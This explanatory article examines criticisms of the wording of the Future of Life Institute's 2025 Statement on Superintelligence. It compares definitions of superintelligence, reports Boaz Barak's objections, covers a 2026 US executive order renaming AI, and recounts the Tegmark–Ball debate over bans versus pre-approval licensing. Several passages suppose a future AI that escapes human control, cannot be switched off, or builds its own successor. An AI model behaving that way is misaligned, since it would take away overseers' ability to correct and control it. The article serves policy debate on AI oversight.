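# Criticisms of the wording of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

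## The text of the statement and how it was released

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence open letter about artificial intelligence (AI), released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which roughly means AI far better than any human at almost every kind of mental work. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed in the first days, and critics were just as quick to object to the wording. Some said that "superintelligence" had no usable definition, and others said that nobody could measure the two conditions or turn the sentence into law. Supporters mostly replied that the statement had not been proposed as a law.

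The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates from 2014. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who now chairs it; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who is now its chief executive; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its homepage lists AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as its fields. FLI is an advocacy group that lobbies governments in the United States and Europe, makes grants and runs public campaigns. It had organised open letters on AI before the Statement on Superintelligence.

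### The sentence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is thirty words long. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that is "not lifted before" two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

"Prohibition" is a stronger word than "pause", which would suggest an end date. The "call for" a prohibition is not addressed to anyone, so it is unclear whether a national legislature should impose it, or the parties to a treaty, or conceivably the companies on themselves. The statement also doesn't specify where the prohibition would apply. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney who signed, described it in Asia Times as a "call for a global ban", but Williams added the word "global". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley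 who also signed, denied in a comment for the launch that the proposal was a ban, or even a moratorium, "in the usual sense".

The Statement calls for a prohibition on "the development of superintelligence", which covers building it as well as releasing it. News reports blurred this distinction. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a ban that lasts until the technology "can be deployed safely". A company that built a superintelligence and kept it in its own data centre would breach the prohibition in the Statement, but it might comply with the ban as Bloomberg reported it.

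How much earlier work counts as "development" is harder to settle from the words alone, and signatories have read them differently. Williams took the Statement as a call for superintelligence research to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, a signatory who publishes a newsletter on AI as thezvi, read it far more narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. On his reading, the signatories object to any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, but not to building or using ordinary AI systems. Williams's reading would have required some laboratories to drop research programmes in October 2025, while Mowshowitz's would have allowed most of their work to continue until a system came close to the threshold, though it is unclear where that threshold lies.

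The Statement joins its two conditions with "and", so neither scientific consensus nor public support is enough alone to end the prohibition. The phrase "not lifted before" also makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient. A government that kept the prohibition for some other reason after both conditions were met would not contradict the Statement. Paraphrases that use "until" tend to lose this point, because a ban "until" some event sounds like one that expires when the event occurs.

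The first condition requires a consensus that development "will be" done safely, which is a prediction about what developers will actually do. Scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it, in which case the condition would not be met. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a longer manifesto that FLI organised in March 2026, repeats the demand, but the text on Stop the Race to Replace's *Say No To Reckless AI* says "can be done". This is a weaker condition because it requires only agreement that safe development is possible. The 2025 statement also requires that development be done "controllably", which is separate from "safely" because a system might do no harm and yet be impossible for anyone to correct or switch off.

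The second condition is "strong public buy-in." It does not specify what the public must buy into, though presumably the public is to approve the building of superintelligence. It also does not specify whether "public" means one country or the whole world, or how the public would be asked. The statement does not quantify "broad" or "strong."

### The context paragraph and the press release

FLI published the sentence with other text around it, and several of the later disputes depend on whether a critic reads the Statement alone or together with that text.

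A short introduction labelled "Context" appears directly above the statement on the web page. In it, FLI writes that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, but that many leading companies also say they aim to build superintelligence within a decade. FLI describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It then lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to national security and human extinction.

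The label and layout separate the context paragraph from the Statement's demand, so a signatory has arguably endorsed only the Statement's thirty words. The description of superintelligence and the exemption for useful tools appear only in the context paragraph above it. In practice, supporters read the two together. Jeffrey Ladish, a signatory whose comment Mowshowitz reprinted, said that "the letter" defines superintelligence, and then quoted the context paragraph. The criticism that the Statement leaves its key word undefined is therefore correct only if the context paragraph is excluded.

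FLI also wrote in the context paragraph that the Statement was meant to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Common knowledge is a technical term for something more than a widely held view. Suppose that a thousand researchers each privately think the race to superintelligence is reckless, but each assumes that the other 999 are comfortable with it. Anyone who voices the view expects to stand alone. Once all of them have signed a public list and read the names on it, each knows what the others think, and knows that the others know it too. They can then act together in ways that were too risky before. A sentence can create common knowledge without being a workable policy, and much of the defence of the Statement relies on this. However, opposing a rush is a milder position than wanting a prohibition, which is what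 the Statement demands, and plenty of people could hold only the milder one.

The press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is worded more loosely still. (FLI's page now carries the date 27 March 2026, although the release announces the launch as happening "today".) Hardin quotes the Statement in full near the end, but the opening paragraph paraphrases it without mentioning scientific consensus, so that the prohibition lasts until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". This changes the test from whether scientists believe the technology is safe and controllable to whether it actually is. Experts may agree and be mistaken, or a system may be safe before most of them accept that it is. Hardin also defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most"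 cognitive tasks, while the context paragraph has "essentially all", a conflict that matters when deciding which systems the prohibition would cover.

The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes further confusion. It usually means AI that roughly matches the range of a capable human's cognitive abilities. This is less demanding than superintelligence, since a system could do everything a competent professional does without surpassing the best human in every field. The Statement is only about superintelligence, but in a supporting comment in the same press release, Jon Wolfsthal, a former official on the US National Security Council, spoke about AGI throughout and wanted it held back until its developers know that it cannot escape human control. A prohibition that began at AGI would take effect considerably earlier than the one in the Statement.

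### Release and signatures

Bloomberg's story is time-stamped 4:01 a.m. UTC on 22 October 2025, one minute past midnight in New York, so reporters had probably received the text in advance under embargo. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that more than 800 experts and public figures had signed by then, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. FLI announced a national opinion poll on the same day. It then opened the list to everyone, and by that evening it was advertising more than 15,000 signatures.

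Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures a few days later, more than the 31,810 now shown for FLI's best-known earlier letter, from 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, gave a figure of over 50,000 in its newsletter. FLI's newsletter at the end of October was titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, but its body says "almost 65,000", so the true number was presumably just under that. Growth then slowed sharply. A copy of the campaign page from July 2026 shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaigning organisation.

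The highest figure is 134,015, on the page where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists its open letters. It is hard to interpret because it is nearly double the July count, and the entry dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, a month before its release. A late surge or the addition of names from other petitions could explain the gap, but FLI gives no explanation on the page. The safest claim is that more than 70,000 people had signed by mid-2026. FLI says that it checks signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. These checks help establish whether a signature is real, but not how the signer understood the sentence.

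### The two statements of 2023

Two earlier texts explain why the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose so short a form for the statement. FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter ran to several paragraphs. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described this call as "specific".

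Two months later, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. FLI evidently used it as a model for the 2025 statement. Both preambles refer to common knowledge of "the growing number of experts and public figures" and describe the text below as a "succinct statement".

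The 2025 Statement falls between the two. It is more prescriptive than the extinction statement because a government would have to enact a prohibition, but not a priority. Unlike the pause letter, it doesn't mention a date or a specific model. Mowshowitz had refused to sign the pause letter, which he thought had done lasting damage to the cause. He signed the 2025 Statement and stressed that it was not a call to pause now or to stop building ordinary AI systems. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, nevertheless called it a "Stop AI" letter within days.

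The middle position also exposed the Statement to complaints that neither predecessor had faced in quite the same form. The extinction statement was too general to need operationalising, that is, turning into rules and tests that someone could apply, and the pause letter came with at least the beginnings of such rules. The 2025 sentence has the force of a policy without the particulars. The main objections are these:

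- "Superintelligence" is too loose a word for anyone to know what they are agreeing to prohibit.
- Nobody could write the sentence into law without making choices that would drive signatories away. The policy analyst Dean Ball said that any operational version "would not feel nice to sign".
- Scientists cannot establish that a superintelligence is safe before one exists, so the first condition amounts to a permanent ban.
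- Enforcing the prohibition worldwide would take a global authority with almost unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger it guards against.
- "Strong public buy-in" has no measure, and perhaps no precedent. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met such a test.
- The signatories agree on the sentence and on very little else, so their number is weak evidence of support for any particular policy.

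## An OpenAI researcher's refusal: what "superintelligence" means

Soon after the statement's release, Max Tegmark posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, to ask for more signatures. In the post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), he mentioned an employee of a leading AI company who wanted to sign but feared the effect on his career.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer science professor who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, replied in the comments. The team tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Barak wrote that any OpenAI employee who wanted to sign should do so, and that he did not believe signing would harm them. A former employee doubted that he could rule out retaliation by other people, and Barak agreed that nobody could give absolute guarantees. But he would not sign the statement himself. He found the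 text "vague, hard to operationalize", and expected any attempt to base laws on it to go badly.

Barak does sign some open statements. His name is on the signatory list copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), along with more than 1,100 other signatures from employees of AI companies. So his objection was to the 2025 statement in particular. He complained that "superintelligence" has no agreed definition, and that nobody has said what counts as working on superintelligence, as opposed to working on AI in general. The second problem would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. He also predicted that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy, which has little to do with the statement's wording.

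### Whether FLI defined the word

The thirty-word Statement does not define superintelligence, but its context paragraph describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Jeffrey Ladish quoted this definition in his signatory comment. He added, in a passage that thezvi reprinted, that such systems would not be limited to mathematics and coding and could out-think humans in "all strategic domains", including persuasion, hacking, research and politics.

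However, FLI published a second definition for the same launch. The definition in Hardin's press release has "most" cognitive tasks instead of "essentially all" and leaves out "significantly".

Suppose a company builds a system that beats every living person at 700 of 1,000 cognitive tasks, which range from proving theorems to calming an angry customer, but does worse than a competent adult at the other 300. The system is a superintelligence on Hardin's definition, because 700 out of 1,000 is most, but not on the definition in the context paragraph, because nobody would describe 70% as "essentially all". Whether the company has breached the prohibition therefore depends on which FLI page's definition the regulator uses.

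If the 700 include persuasion, hacking, research and politics, the system fits Ladish's description of superintelligence but not the definition he quotes.

Hardin's test also omits "significantly," which changes what counts as superintelligence. A second system might beat the best human at 990 of the 1,000 tasks, but only slightly each time. It would pass Hardin's test. It would also cover "essentially all" of the tasks, but because it would not *significantly* outperform anyone, it probably would not count under the context paragraph.

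Both definitions also depend on how someone counts tasks. Programming could appear on the list as one task or as 200, one for each language and type of bug. A system that is superb at programming but poor at dealing with people could therefore score 70% on one list and 40% on another. This affects "most" more than "essentially all", because a system that is better than everyone at nearly everything will score highly on almost any sensible list.

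The word "most" was probably loose drafting, but inexact wordings get repeated. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* defines the organisers' term as AI that outperforms humans on "all" cognitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exempt a system that merely matched humans on even one task.

### Good and Bostrom

The older literature is more consistent than Barak's complaint suggests. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, used "ultraintelligent" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) for a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to popularise the current term, tentatively defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". Even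 a superhuman chess program does not qualify, because it is strong in only one domain.

| Definition | Whom the system must beat | At what | By how much | Does the 70% system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly | No |
| Future of Life Institute, context paragraph | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly | No |
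| Hardin, press release | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | Any margin | Yes |

Unlike the press release, the context paragraph is close to a paraphrase of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It replaces "virtually all" with "essentially all" and "greatly" with "significantly". An AI researcher who read the paragraph in October 2025 would have recognised the idea immediately.

Barak could fairly reply that neither Good nor Bostrom supplies a test. Bostrom doesn't specify how many domains a system can fail in and still exceed humans in "virtually all" of them. He was writing about possible futures and didn't need to settle this, but a regulator would. The better version of Barak's complaint seems to be that there is broad agreement on the idea of superintelligence but none on where it starts. All four definitions include a system that beats everyone at everything by a wide margin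 and exclude a spam filter. The disputes are about systems in between, which companies would presumably build first.

### How signatories used the word

Some of the signatories whom Hardin quotes in the press release meant something else by "superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry wrote that it would "by definition" result in a power that people could neither understand nor control. If that is part of the definition, the Statement's first condition is impossible to meet, because scientists cannot correctly agree that something uncontrollable by definition will be done controllably. On Fry's definition, the prohibition would be permanent, and the words after "not lifted before" would have no effect.

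None of the definitions in the table includes this. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which assumes that such a machine could be docile. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the same sentence as Fry, also wrote as though the problem had a solution. He discussed how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", and wanted scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. Fry and Bengio mean different things by "superintelligence", but Fry can still sign consistently with his own view, since someone who wants a permanent ban can support one that lasts at least until two conditions are met.

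Joseph Gordon-Levitt, also an actor, used the word in a sense further from the definitions. He objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children, and turns people into "slop junkies" for advertising revenue, and said that this is what big technology companies mean by "Superintelligence". Companion chatbots and feeds of generated video already existed in October 2025, and none of them outperformed all humans at anything close to most cognitive tasks. A prohibition on superintelligence in FLI's sense would have left them all on sale. Gordon-Levitt does have a point about the companies, though. Marketing AI Institute noted at the time that AI laboratories at OpenAI and Meta had begun to call themselves "superintelligence labs", so it is understandable that people connect the word with those companies' products.

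FLI picked these two actors' comments for publicity, and they are weak evidence of how tens of thousands of other signatories understood the statement. But neither comment fits FLI's own definition of superintelligence, which appears in the same press release.

### A definition with numbers

Some of the Statement's supporters had been working on a much more precise definition of a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a paper with Bengio, Tegmark and others that proposed a way to measure it. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary, the paper defines AGI as a system with the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. The researchers divided intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, mathematics and memory, and scored AI models against them. GPT-4 scored 27%, and they estimated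 GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, at 57%. The models scored high in knowledge and mathematics but had serious weaknesses in memory and speed.

The percentage measures how much of an educated adult's range a system covers, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean it is more than halfway to superintelligence. A score of 100% would mean parity with a well-educated adult, who loses to a grandmaster at chess and to a good barrister in court. Under the context paragraph's definition, a superintelligence must beat both at their own work by a clear margin, along with specialists in nearly every other field. A system that scored 100% could still fall far short of this, and the scale could not measure by how much.

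The paper does help show the problem with "most". Suppose the invented system's strengths cover seven of the ten domains, and it does worse than an educated adult in the other three. It would already be a superintelligence by the press release's standard, even though it had not reached AGI by the paper's. AGI is supposed to be the lower bar, so FLI can hardly have wanted a definition that lets a system reach superintelligence first.

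FLI could have answered Barak more fully by taking the paper's ten domains and setting a higher pass mark, such as the best living human in each domain plus a stated margin. A fixed list settles most of the argument about how to count tasks. Testing against the best humans would be expensive, and people would argue over the margin. This definition would not have fitted into a thirty-word sentence, but it could have gone on a linked page.

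### Telling one kind of work from another

Even a perfect definition of superintelligence would not resolve Barak's complaint about development. Applying such a definition means testing a finished system and comparing the results with what people can do, but a prohibition on development has to identify which unfinished work is banned. Much the same chips, data and training methods could produce an ordinary chatbot or a system that turns out to outperform everyone, and developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained it. Dean Ball raised a version of this problem with Tegmark, using a hypothetical GPT-7.

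One option is to go by what the developer is trying to do. The Future of Life Institute comes close to this in the context paragraph, where it singles out companies with the "stated goal" of building superintelligence. But a company can quickly change its stated goal and continue the same training run. A rule based on stated goals would mostly give companies a reason not to disclose them.

Zvi Mowshowitz's test, a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, avoids this by looking at likely results. That is the right thing to look at, but applying the test requires a forecast. Two honest engineers might put the chance for the same training run at 1% and at 30%, and Mowshowitz does not say how much is "substantial". In October 2025, he was not worried about the practical effect. He argued that the Statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within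 a few years, so on their own view any reasonable version of the policy would barely affect AI development in that time.

That reassurance weakens as the threshold gets closer. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that by December 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was warning that superintelligence was coming soon. For anyone who agrees with Wang, the kind of large training run that looked like ordinary product work in 2025 may now have a substantial chance of crossing that threshold.

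Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. If AI research is among the invented system's 700 tasks, the system still falls well short of superintelligence on FLI's stricter definition, but a company that used it to develop its own successor might be doing exactly what the signatories want to stop. Counting tasks would miss this danger because AI research counts the same as any other task. Mowshowitz's test does identify it, which is a good reason to prefer his reading despite the guesswork.

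Barak's complaint therefore seems to describe the Statement accurately, but it is less clear that it is a reason not to sign. Tegmark answered in the post that exact terms could wait until there was political will for a ban.

### Norms, laws and secrecy

Another commenter replied to Barak that he had mistaken the Statement for a call for laws, which it does not mention. The commenter listed restraints that people had adopted without legislation:

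- the 1975 Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA research, in which biologists combine genetic material from different organisms
- voluntary technical standards against email abuse
- international guidelines on planetary protection in space exploration
- the press's habit of not naming victims of sexual assault

In these cases, the commenter argued, strong consensus and moral pressure had been enough, though perhaps they would not be enough for AI.

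This is a decent answer to Barak's worry about bad laws, but a much weaker one to his worry about vagueness. The biologists who asked their colleagues to hold off in the 1970s specified which types of experiment they meant, and a newspaper editor can easily tell what counts as a name. A voluntary norm against developing superintelligence would leave each laboratory to decide whether its next model counted, and the laboratories in the greatest hurry would have the strongest reasons to decide that it didn't.

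Barak believes that transparency is key to AI going well, and he expects that under a prohibition companies or nations would keep developing AI in secret. He gave no evidence for this prediction in the comment, and clearer wording in the Statement would not address it. A laboratory at risk of prosecution would plausibly publish less, but how much less would depend on inspections and penalties, which the Statement does not mention.

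### The government's "Super Intelligence"

In 2026 the word "superintelligence" acquired an official American meaning almost unrelated to Good's or Bostrom's. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

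Giella reports that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever an existing federal statute covers under "artificial intelligence". The order sets no threshold of ability. Roughly, the statute covers any machine-based system that uses objectives set by people to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. A spam filter or a program that recommends films plausibly fits this description. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, advised that the order changes federal terminology, but that the scope of federal law stays the same unless Congress amends the statutes.

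Read with the government's vocabulary, the Statement calls for a prohibition on developing any AI, including spam filters. The context paragraph doesn't prevent this reading. FLI contrasts "innovative AI tools", which it welcomes, with superintelligence, which it fears, but the government's term "Super Intelligence" covers the tools too. Sriram Krishnan misdescribed the Statement when he called it a "Stop AI" letter in October 2025, but his description would be correct under the official usage of a year later.

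No careful reader should interpret the Statement this way. FLI published it eleven months before the order, when the word had a different meaning, and Trump's instruction binds only the executive branch. But people who see the sentence without that context, in a headline or a petition, could misread it. Spelling helps readers tell the meanings apart, since the industry usually writes one word and the order uses two capitalised ones, but nobody can hear the difference in speech. Even opponents of the new name mix up the spellings. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, used the two-word spelling for the old meaning when he promised that Congress would not use the term except for a model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

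Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms on the websites of federal departments that are supposed to have switched. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A federal official summarising that demand in the approved vocabulary would have to use nearly the same term for what Sanders wants paused and what he wants banned.

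Trump also asked for a new legal definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one. If Congress enacted a definition as wide as the current one, anyone who wanted to turn the Statement into a bill would have to use another word for its subject or first override the statutory definition. A definition limited to systems that far exceed human abilities would give the Statement's key word the settled meaning that Barak said it lacked. However, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, and Wiley expects the points in that speech to shape the definition.

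## The Tegmark–Ball debate: whether the statement could become a law

Dean Ball doubted that any legislature could define superintelligence without banning things people want. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He argued the point with Max Tegmark in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates released on 21 November, a month after the Statement. The host, Liron Shapira, took the question for debate almost word for word from the Statement.

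Ball opened by saying that his fundamental objection was how nebulous the ideas of a ban and of superintelligence were. Tegmark answered that a good law would not need to define superintelligence, and later said that FLI had left the Statement vague on purpose.

### Ball's argument from the statute

Tegmark opened by complaining that the United States has more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence, while the makers of medicines, cars and aircraft have to convince independent scientists that their products are safe enough. Ball replied that governments impose those requirements through laws, so a ban on superintelligence would need a statute that defined the term. He expected any definition to also outlaw systems that most people would be glad to have.

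Ball asked the audience to imagine a system that has solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics and packed a century of progress in some sciences into ten years, or even five. It runs experiments that speed up AI research, and it reasons about law and writes code better than any person. Ball guessed that such a system would exist by roughly 2030 and would not pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. He called it GPT-7, two generations after OpenAI's then-current GPT-5. He predicted that a ban would in practice allow GPT-6 but block GPT-7 because somebody had decided it was too scary. Only a government-approved group could then do the research needed to find out whether GPT-7 was safe, and Ball thought that restriction would itself be dangerous.

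Ball's GPT-7 example doesn't show that every definition fails. He asked how GPT-7 could not count as superintelligent, but then conceded that it did not meet Bostrom's definition. A statute that copied FLI's context paragraph, which follows that definition, would therefore probably leave GPT-7 legal. Ball listed abilities in mathematics, science, programming and law, but didn't mention persuasion, military strategy or managing people. A system that lacked those would not outperform all humans on "essentially all" tasks.

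Ball's better point was that superintelligence needs a more precise definition now than it did ten years ago, because the field is closer to building it. He borrowed a comparison from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which a driver setting out for Chicago needs only the name of the city, but one who has nearly arrived needs the neighbourhood, the street and the house number. In this comparison, Bostrom's 2014 definition gives only the city. Ball said that the AI Action Plan avoided the words "superintelligence" and "AGI" because the many people who wrote it could not be sure they meant the same thing by them.

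Ball also assumed that GPT-7 would be harmless, which is the point in dispute. GPT-7 would be able to speed up AI research, and Tegmark fears that ability most because a system that has it can help build its own successor. Ball answered that every general-purpose technology improves itself: people used iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and neither process ran out of control. Tegmark replied that humans had always been part of those loops and had set the pace. He contrasted them with a nuclear explosion, in which one decaying atom sets off two, then four, then eight, with nobody to slow it down. On Tegmark's view, a definition that covered GPT-7 might be working as intended.

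Tegmark could have replied that the Statement would permit GPT-7 once scientists broadly agreed that its development would be safe and the public supported it. Ball stipulates that the system is safe, which assumes the knowledge that the first condition requires. A real legislator would have the list of the system's abilities, but its safety would still be in dispute.

### Tegmark's first reply: name the outcomes instead

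Tegmark said the law was "actually quite easy" to write. It would list outcomes that society will not accept and require each company to show that its system is unlikely to cause them. His examples were teaching terrorists to make biological weapons and overthrowing the US government. The maker of a very powerful system would also have to show that it could keep the system under control. A company that failed to make its case could try again with a better one.

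This is a pre-approval regime, in which a maker must satisfy an independent body before releasing a product. Tegmark modeled it on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, and illustrated it with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe limb defects. The "dumb way" to respond, he said, would have been a special ban on medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs. Such a ban would not stop a drug that destroyed the kidneys instead. He said the sensible way is to make the company measure every side effect and benefit, and then have experts with no financial stake compare them.

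Tegmark said that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but that figure is far too high. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States, because the FDA had withheld approval. The real history supports pre-approval better than his version does.

In *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's fuller transcript of the same debate, Tegmark explains how he would avoid burying companies in paperwork. The regulator would sort systems into classes by the rough plausibility of harm, as it does with drugs. A translation program would face very easy requirements, because the worst it is likely to do is embarrass somebody. A leading system for designing proteins or DNA would face harder ones. In the top classes, the company would need a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe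 for a stated use. Tegmark thought that nobody could yet make such a case for a superintelligence, and he was content to wait 20 years for one.

Tegmark also offered nuclear reactors as a model. By his account, a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building, and is then free to choose its own design. This shows how a law can control a danger without defining a "dangerous reactor", but somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept. A hundred reactors that only just met the limit would have about one meltdown a century between them, and a government can choose to accept that. Tegmark did not suggest a tolerable figure for the risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

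The regime also still needs some definitions, because legislators have to specify who must apply. Ball gave an example from the FDA's own field. Lumina, a company, released a genetically engineered bacterium that people brush onto their teeth and that is supposed to prevent cavities for life. Ball said Lumina did not have to consult the FDA because the product counts as a probiotic under the statute. Tegmark's test for AI, whether "plausible experts" think a system could cause harm, would be at least as open to argument.

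But mistakes would do less harm under a pre-approval statute than under a ban. If the definition of superintelligence wrongly covered GPT-7, a ban would stop anyone from building it, while a pre-approval statute would require OpenAI to produce evidence and wait. This is an advantage of Tegmark's approach, provided that the regulator eventually approves harmless systems.

### Whether this is still the Statement

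Ball said at once that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime instead of a ban. Tegmark did not dispute this description and replied that the idea was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech". In his closing statement, Ball said that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the actual Statement.

Ball was mostly right about this, as a comparison of the two proposals shows.

| | The Statement | Tegmark's pre-approval regime |
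|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Superintelligence | AI systems in general, with stricter rules for riskier ones |
| Activity controlled | Development | Release, and perhaps development |
| Who judges safety | Scientists, by broad consensus | Independent experts at a regulator |
| Role of the public | Must give strong buy-in | None specified |
| What approval covers | The technology as a whole | One system at a time |

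Tegmark was least clear about how the rules would apply to development. A drug company can synthesise a new molecule before it asks permission to sell it. Under similar rules, a company could train a superintelligence, use it internally and apply for approval only when it wanted customers. The single "very light requirement" that Tegmark said he would start with applies at that late stage, since the company would make its case before launch. His other comparisons involve earlier permission. A company needs permission before it builds a reactor, and he pointed out that he may not begin plutonium research at MIT however careful he promises to be. He also said that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before people can control it. Presumably he wants the most dangerous class to need approval before training starts, but he never said when the company would have to apply.

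Tegmark's description leaves out public buy-in, so experts who weigh harms against benefits could approve a system that most voters do not want.

If Tegmark is right that nobody can make the safety case, the regime would still keep superintelligence off the market for now, which would carry out a large part of the Statement. But supporting the regime does not commit anyone to supporting the Statement, or the reverse. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, signed the Statement because he opposes a rush to superintelligence. He also believes patients should have a right to try unapproved medicines that might save their lives, and he does not love the idea of an FDA for AI. He said he might "hold my nose and go for it" if nothing better were available. He thought it counted in Ball's favour that the FDA was everyone's first analogy.

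### Ball's case against pre-approval

Ball denied that aviation regulators do what Tegmark wants. He said the Federal Aviation Administration does not make a manufacturer prove that its plane will never crash, because nobody can prove a negative. It asks the manufacturer to state positive facts about parts and procedures, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, or who is responsible for risk at the company. He asked what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything.

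Tegmark agreed about the aircraft. The government wants one high-level number, such as the average flying hours before a failure, and the company works out how to achieve it. This leaves Ball's question open, since a general-purpose AI system has thousands of possible failures rather than an obvious one to count, as a plane has. Ball then said that if Tegmark could turn his worries into an empirical test with an acceptable score, "you don't even need to pass a law". Ball thought the laboratories would probably just run the test if enough credible people backed it. Tegmark did not name a test, and argued that the burden should fall on the company, because even the makers of thalidomide could not have predicted how it would do harm.

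Ball's record shows that evidence of a specific dangerous ability can persuade him to support regulation. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI models that might help someone cause a catastrophe, because he doubted that larger versions of existing models would have that ability. Then OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and did much better in biology and hacking. Ball changed his mind about those risks and supported a more tailored bill, SB 53, the following year. He had not seen a comparable path from a specific ability to human extinction. Tegmark's answer is, in effect, that it may be too late to regulate by the time such a path is visible, and Ball's method has no safeguard against that.

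Ball also worried about scope creep, in which a regulator set up for one danger takes on others. He compared two panels. In the first, the nine justices of the Supreme Court would vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. Ball would not support such a law, but it did not trouble him, because he expected the justices to clear GPT-7 unanimously. The second panel would include union representatives and other stakeholders, and would also consider jobs and the economy. Ball thought it might well block the same model. He expected democratic politics to push any AI regulator from the first arrangement towards the second.

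Tegmark conceded that he could see this becoming very political. He had talked to many of the first signatories, and some had signed because they feared that superintelligence would make workers economically obsolete. The Statement's context paragraph also lists that fear. A regulator that refused GPT-7 over job losses would therefore be doing what many signatories wanted, so supporters of the Statement can't easily dismiss the possibility as an abuse. To avoid this problem, Tegmark proposed starting with only the requirement about overthrowing the government and leaving everything else to a later political debate.

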